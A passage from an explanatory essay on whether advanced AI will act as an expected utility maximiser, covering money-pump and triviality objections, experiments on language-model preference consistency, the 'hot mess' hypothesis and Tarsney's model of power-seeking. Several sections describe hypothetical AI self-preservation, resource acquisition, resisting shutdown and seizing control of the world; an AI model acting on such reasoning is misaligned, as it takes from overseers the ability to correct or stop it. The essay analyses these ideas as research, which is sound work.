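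Bales borrows this point, but it raises a problem for the revised premise. Training will mostly remove inconsistencies from common situations, whereas an adversary can look for unusual situations. Training may therefore have the least effect in the situations where exploitation is a serious risk.

Dai's second possibility is that developers deliberately limit how much computing power an AI uses, as the researcher Eric Drexler had proposed for safety. The AI might then tolerate some incoherence because removing it would take too much computing power. But computing is getting cheaper, so developers would have to treat it as more costly than it is, and anyone who stopped doing so could gain a large competitive advantage.

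The third is that the developers want the system to remain incoherent. Peter Eckersley suggested that an AI could handle moral uncertainty by assigning each decision at random to a subagent representing one moral theory. Such a system resembles Bales's board, except that its subagents might be able to rewrite the whole system. Dai points out that one subagent could take an opportunity to make the system coherent in the way it prefers, or several could agree to merge.

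### Preferences in language models

We can partly check whether more capable systems have more consistent preferences. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed these in pairs to 23 language models and asked each model which it preferred, allowing only "A" or "B". They repeated the questions with the options in both orders and combined the answers into a probability for each pair.

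To test transitivity, Mazeika and colleagues drew sets of three outcomes at random and looked for cycles. Random choices would make about a quarter of the sets cyclic. Fewer than 1% were cyclic in the largest models, and the rate fell as models did better on a test of general knowledge. They also estimated how much the models valued gambles, such as a 50% chance of $100, and compared these values with the probability-weighted average of the prizes' utilities. Expected utility theory requires the two to be equal, and they were closer in larger models.

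Their evidence on completeness is much weaker. They treat a model's preferences as more complete when it chooses more decisively, but an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes also satisfies completeness. And a model that has to answer "A" or "B" cannot report a preferential gap. To detect such a gap, they would have to improve an option slightly and see whether the model's choices changed, as in Thornley's example of the egg and the extra dollar.

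The same models were less consistent when they could answer freely. When asked questions such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest estimated utility more than 60% of the time, but there were still many exceptions.

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) found in *Do large language models rank moral values?* that combining answers can hide inconsistency. They gave five models pairs of short stories about wrongdoing and asked which was morally worse. The stories illustrated seven moral principles at six levels of severity, and each pair appeared in both orders, making 12 sets of choices per model. In 36 of the 60 sets, the options the model favoured fitted a single ranking. The model followed that ranking at least 90% of the time in only 8 sets. GPT-5.2 did best, passing the first test in 10 of its 12 sets and the second in 6.

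Reversing the order of the stories changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations, in 26 of 30 comparisons. Yet when Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all 12 sets, four of the five models appeared to have a consistent ranking. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, this ranking did not appear in any individual set.

The difference from *Utility Engineering* is smaller than it looks. Seven principles form 35 sets of three, and a single cycle is enough to fail the test. If each set had an independent 1% chance of being cyclic, about 30% of the tests would fail, compared with the 40% that did. Someone choosing at random would pass about once in 400 tests. The models' preferences therefore have a good deal of order, but that order depends heavily on how someone asks about them.

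Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested whether the remaining inconsistency is just noise. They used seven models whose weights anyone can download. The models compared jokes, city populations, the half-lives of isotopes, and people a runaway car might kill. If a model has one ranking with independent random noise, and it usually prefers A to B and B to C, it should prefer A to C at least as reliably as it makes either of those choices. The models broke this rule more often than such noise could explain, even when the wording and order of the questions stayed fixed.

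A model can break the rule without having circular preferences, for example by choosing A over B and B over C 90% of the time, but A over C only 80% of the time. Some models did have circular preferences, however. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues explain this with the paradox that affects Bales's board. A model may contain several consistent rankings, learned from people with different values, and use different ones on different occasions. A statistical mixture of rankings often predicted new answers better than a single ranking did. But the mixture need not reflect different values. Describing the answers of one small model, OLMo 3 7B, about city populations took the equivalent of almost five rankings, even though there is only one correct order.

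Models also make cyclic judgements about the quality of written answers. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports that GPT-4o violated transitivity in 4.7% of cases, Llama-4 in 12.2% and Gemini-2.5 in 15.3%.

None of these experiments offered the models a series of trades. A cycle in separate answers shows that a model might accept each step of a money pump if it considered the step alone. It doesn't show whether the model would pay for the step, or keep trading after seeing that it had already paid to leave its starting point. An experiment on Avoidance would need to give the model something to lose and let it remember its earlier trades.

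### The hot mess hypothesis

In 2023 the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed that more intelligent entities tend to behave less coherently, so advanced AI may fail by being a "hot mess" rather than by consistently pursuing a bad goal. He asked one group of people to rank AI models, humans, animals and organisations by intelligence, and another group to rank them by coherence. Entities that the first group ranked as more intelligent tended to seem less coherent to the second. But people may call an organisation incoherent because its departments pursue different aims, and that doesn't necessarily make it easy to exploit.

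Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, whose authors include Sohl-Dickstein, replaced these impressions with a measurement. They gave models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the error in the model's average behaviour, and variance measures how much its attempts differ from each other. Hägele and colleagues define incoherence as variance divided by total error. If bias² falls from 6 to 1 while variance falls from 4 to 2, incoherence rises from 40% to 67%, even though the model has improved in both respects.

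Variance is a different property from violating the axioms. A taxi passenger who always goes round the same loop has circular preferences but no variance. An agent that picks at random between two options may satisfy every axiom despite its high variance, if it is indifferent between them.

The experiments tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, but that does not fully explain the pattern. When Hägele and colleagues grouped the answers to each science question by length, the longer answers were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were much less consistent.

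Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions but less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Averaging several attempts reduced the variance, as statistical theory predicts, but an agent acting in the world often can't undo an action and try again. Giving models a larger reasoning budget also helped slightly in most cases.

A simpler experiment by Hägele and colleagues bears more directly on whether training produces a maximiser. They trained models of different sizes to imitate a program that finds the minimum of a mathematical function step by step. Larger models got closer to the minimum, but their bias fell faster than their variance. This means the models learned what the goal was sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

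## What expected utility maximisation would predict about AI behaviour

The last premise of the EU argument, Informativeness, is that knowing that an AI's choices fit expected utility theory would help people predict what it will do. Bales rejects this premise more firmly than the other two, because any behaviour fits some utility function.

### A utility function for everything

An agent has an apple. It pays a penny to swap the apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. Like the taxi passenger, it seems to have paid three pence and gained nothing. But perhaps it wants a banana at time 1, a carrot at time 2 and an apple at time 3. If having the right fruit at each time is worth 10 pence to it, the three trades bring it 30 − 3 = 27 pence, whereas keeping the apple throughout would have brought it 10. On this description, its preferences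 are transitive and it has made the best choices available.

We can describe any agent as maximising expected utility by assigning positive utility to each action it actually performs and zero to everything else. Bales concludes that we therefore learn nothing about how an AGI will act from the claim that it will act as if maximising expected utility.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, had made this objection in a 2018 forum post, *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*. Let h be everything that has happened so far and a be a possible action. Then define

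U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would do a after h, and 0 otherwise.

The agent scores 1 at every step, and an agent that behaved differently would score less. This works for a robot that constantly twitches, and for an agent that always takes the action whose name begins with "A". It is hard to see how anyone could exploit these agents, since they don't seem to want anything. Shah allows that such an agent could be intelligent in a sense, because it might contain an accurate model of the world that never affects its actions. Nobody would build one, but that is a fact about builders that no coherence argument establishes.

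Shah argues that this doesn't make von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem empty, because most of its axioms concern gambles. If we only watch an agent follow one course of events in a world without chance, the only axiom left to test is transitivity, and we can satisfy it by ranking what the agent chose above what it didn't. The theorem is useful as advice to someone who already has probabilistic beliefs and consistent preferences.

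We can explain an agent's behaviour by adjusting its credences as well as its utilities. A man who goes out without an umbrella every rainy day may enjoy getting wet, or he may be certain each time that the rain is about to stop. Bales therefore says in a note that we must constrain an AGI's credences as well as its utilities, perhaps by assuming that its credences roughly match the evidence. The AI researcher Richard Ngo similarly argued in 2019 that some strange set of initial beliefs would justify whatever an agent has done so far.

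Bales credits Shah and Eric Drexler with applying the triviality objection to AI, and cites philosophers who discussed the underlying problem in the early 1990s. His new contribution is to present the objection as one of three separate objections to the EU argument, and to ask what we would have to add to make the argument informative.

### What the preferences are about

The fruit example works by redescribing the outcomes. If the outcomes are amounts of fruit and money, the agent has circular preferences and has lost three pence. If they also include times, its preferences aren't circular, but it hasn't lost anything either. A defender of the EU argument therefore has to use the same list of outcomes throughout. Exploitability and Avoidance could be false if the list is short, but if it is detailed enough, any behaviour we observe will fit the theory and we learn nothing from the conclusion.

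Ngo considered defining outcomes either as states, which are snapshots of the world at one moment, or as trajectories, which are whole courses of events. Preferences over states rule out paying for circular taxi rides, but they also rule out some ordinary goals. For example, an author might want at least one person to read her book every year for a thousand years. No snapshot shows whether she has succeeded, because the records may be lost or forged. Preferences over trajectories allow for her goal, but they also allow a passenger to prefer riding in circles.

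Even preferences over states don't clearly rule out the circular journey, because the passenger never returns to exactly the same state. He is older and has new memories. We usually ignore such differences. If someone refuses an ice cream and then accepts the same offer a second later, we call her inconsistent, even though she ends up with an ice cream and a memory of refusing one, which she couldn't have got by accepting the first time. The axioms don't specify which differences to ignore. Ngo concluded that we should stop using formal coherence to predict behaviour and rely instead on the vaguer idea that some agents are goal-directed.

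One commenter tried to rescue Yudkowsky's argument by counting two courses of events as different outcomes only if some process that shapes AI systems might treat them differently. No developer or market would treat one random sequence of a robot's twitches differently from another, so all of these sequences would be the same outcome, and no utility function could rank one above another. This fits Yudkowsky's account, in which programmers and training remove behaviour that is a loss by their criteria.

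A robot that is indifferent between all outcomes can twitch in any way and still count as an expected utility maximiser, so we would also have to exclude widespread indifference. Ngo replied that coherence arguments don't add much if we are going to rely on facts about which goals people will give to AI.

### Coherence as a force

Coherence arguments, such as those from money pumps, may still help predict AI behaviour. In a 2021 post that Thornley quotes, Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, defended the claim that these arguments imply a force for goal-directed behaviour. This is weaker than claiming that they prove AI will be goal-directed, and the triviality objection is less of a problem for it.

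The taxi passenger shows how such a force might work. He already cares about money and about where he is. Stopping him from paying for circular journeys is a much more natural way to make him consistent than giving him a love of them, and it gets him where he wants to go for less money. The twitching robot has no such goals, so there is nothing to make more consistent. On this view, coherence makes an agent better at pursuing goals it already roughly has, and we need some other way to find out what those goals are.

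Another reply appeals to simplicity. A participant in a related discussion accepted that utility theory doesn't strictly exclude any behaviour, but pointed out that assuming an agent has simple goals and beliefs gives very different predictions from assuming it follows simple rules. The participant expected goals to be the better guide to what people do in unusual situations when they have time to think. For example, if roadworks close a driver's usual route, we can predict that she will take a detour if we know she wants to get home, but not if we only know her rule "turn left at the church".

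Bales similarly suggests that an AGI's utility function might be simple, either because simple utility functions are easier to compute with or because successful agents tend to favour simplicity. But simplicity alone isn't enough to predict an AGI's behaviour, because "always twitch" is a simple rule and a utility function that rewards twitching is simple too.

In the LessWrong discussion *Are there other better theories of rational agents?*, one participant asks what observation could count against expected utility theory itself, rather than show that a particular agent doesn't follow it. Another answers that the theory has sometimes predicted the economy correctly in a way that no other theory has. However, economists usually make such predictions by also assuming something about what people want, such as higher wages or cheaper goods. Successful predictions therefore support the theory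 together with those assumptions, and Bales thinks we need the same kind of combination to predict AI behaviour.

We would therefore have to know something about an AGI's goals before we could use the theory to predict much about its behaviour. Bales suggests that if AGI comes from recognisable descendants of current techniques, research on current systems may help. The experiments on language models are a start, since they estimate which outcomes the models favour. But Bales considers the need to know about an AGI's goals a serious drawback.

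### Survival and resources

The prediction that people most want to test is Omohundro's, that advanced AI will try to survive and acquire resources. This is usually called instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same means. Bales discusses it only in a footnote, which describes an AI that gets one unit of utility for each chess game it wins, no matter where or when, and with no limit on the number. The AI will always value another win, so it has a reason to keep running and to obtain more computers. An AI that cared only about winning its next game would have much less reason to do so, though it might still want resources that improved its chances.

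Refuting the argument that advanced AI will maximise expected utility does not refute instrumental convergence, because an agent can violate the axioms and still need to survive to get what it wants. Someone with no preference between a Fabergé egg and a wedding album must still be alive to receive either, and an AI with circular preferences about a rare mineral can still want electricity. Some violations would make a difference, such as the lack of preference between early and late shutdown that Thornley proposes to build into AI, but an AI would have to be specially designed to have it.

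Shah points out that Omohundro's paper on AI drives begins by defining an artificial intelligence as a system that has goals and tries to accomplish them by acting in the world. Omohundro then argues that such a system will come to maximise expected utility and acquire the drives. We can't infer that a system has such goals merely because it acts as if it were maximising some utility function. Shah does expect that an AI that explicitly stores a utility function and maximises it would usually show goal-directed behaviour, because the function would have to be fairly simple, and simple functions seem especially likely to lead to goals.

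Bales makes a similar point about the fear that a slightly wrong utility function would be catastrophic. A function might assign 1 to some courses of events and 0 to the rest. Wrongly assigning 1 to a course of events in which someone stubs a toe would not be catastrophic. The fear makes sense for mistakes about broad goals, such as a mistake about whether people care that their experiences reflect reality.

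Recent arguments for extinction risk often begin with claims about an AI's goals. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which Yudkowsky co-wrote, presents the views of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Its main claims include that superintelligent AI is very likely to exhibit goal-oriented behaviour and very likely to pursue the wrong goals. Its list of key points doesn't mention expected utility. A participant in another forum discussion said that strong pressure to solve problems makes an AI relentless first, and that coherence can come much later.

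### Preferences over actions

An AI could also maximise expected utility when its utility depends on more than the state of the world. One LessWrong contributor describes two trading systems. The first system's utility depends only on profit. The second gets utility 1 if it copies the first when the first would act legally, or if it makes no trade when the first would break the law, and 0 otherwise. The second system maximises expected utility, but it won't commit fraud to make money.

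How such a system would behave depends on how it adds up its utility. If it counts only the decision in front of it, it has no reason to protect its future. But if it counts every correct decision it will ever make, it has such a reason, like the chess player, and might break its rule once in order to follow it for another million steps.

A trading firm can measure profit every day, but courts take much longer to decide whether a trade was legal. Developers could first train the profit-seeker and then train a second system to imitate its legal actions, but this could double the cost, and a sufficiently capable profit-seeker might do harm before the second system was ready. These practical difficulties are reasons, unrelated to money pumps, why developers may prefer systems that care about results.

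### Power under ignorance

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, asks how much we can predict if we assume expected utility maximisation but know almost nothing about the agent's goals. Tarsney is sceptical of the EU argument, citing Bales and Thornley, and adopts expected utility only as the standard account of choosing means to ends. In Tarsney's model, the agent makes a finite series of choices, interspersed with chance events, and reaches one of at least three possible outcomes. Its utilities depend only on the final outcome, so they can't be defined to reward whatever it does.

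To represent ignorance about the agent's utility function, Tarsney imagines drawing it at random. Swapping the utilities of any two outcomes must leave the probability of the function unchanged. Every range of utility functions has some probability, except that the agent almost certainly isn't indifferent between all outcomes. An agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes.

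The simplest result is that if one option leaves open everything that another does and something more, a random agent is more likely to choose it. Suppose one option lets the agent pick X or Y later, and another lets it pick X, Y or Z. If there are no ties, Z is its favourite with probability 1/3, and it then takes the larger menu. Otherwise the two menus are equally good, and it picks one at random. It therefore takes the larger menu with probability

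1/3 + (2/3 × 1/2) = 2/3.

Tarsney also proves the stronger result that if an option widens the range of possibilities in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, a random agent takes it with probability 1. The agent would even accept a small risk of a bad outcome to get it. Survival roughly fits this pattern, because an agent that survives can usually do nothing and let events unfold as if it had died.

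Most real choices open up some possibilities and close off others, and Tarsney proves that no ranking of all situations by power will predict what a random agent does. Suppose there are four outcomes. The agent can rule out one, leaving a 1/3 chance of each of the others, or it can raise the chance of one to 1/2, leaving a 1/6 chance of each of the others. Which option has the higher expected utility depends on how easy the agent is to please.

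| Agent's utilities | Rule out one outcome | Raise the chance of one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes at 1, one at 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| One outcome at 1, three at 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that likes most outcomes wants to avoid the worst one, while an agent that likes only one outcome wants a better chance of getting it. Without knowing which kind of agent is more common, we can't say which option a randomly selected agent will probably choose.

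Absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, is an exception. No expected utility maximiser would rank another situation above it, and something close to it is nearly as attractive. Instrumental convergence is therefore more informative about an AI that has a good chance of taking control of the world than about one surrounded by powerful rivals that it would be very risky to challenge.

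Tarsney doesn't claim that actual AI systems will have random goals. Developers choose their training methods, and may succeed in giving AI an aversion to seeking power. The model also leaves open whether an agent that wants power will take it from others. If a group of friends will all accept any pizza that one of them suggests, each of them has absolute power over the order. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't defer to each other.

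### Several models of AI

Bales sees some merit in the worry that expected utility theory is unnecessary if we need to know an AI's goals anyway, but would rather use the theory alongside other models. These include looser ideas of goal-directedness, game theory for dealings between humans, institutions and AGIs, and the predictive processing model from cognitive science, which treats a mind as constantly predicting what it will perceive and correcting its errors. Bales expects even these models together to miss important considerations and perhaps to mislead.

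Human behaviour gives this approach some support. *Is "VNM-agent" one of several options*, another LessWrong post, observes that people sometimes calculate expected utility and seek power to achieve their goals. At other times they act on friendships, traditions or social roles, even when this plainly works against their stated desires, so a single model would miss much of their behaviour.

But using several models means giving up the single forecast that the EU argument was meant to provide. The models may also disagree. One may treat an AI as having unlimited goals and predict that it will resist being switched off, while another treats the same AI as an imitator of human roles and predicts that it will do as its employer asks. Bales gives no rule for deciding between them, so people could pick the model that supports what they already believe. Researchers could guard against this by recording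 each model's predictions about current systems and checking which come true. Even then, the most successful model might not work for systems far more capable than those tested.
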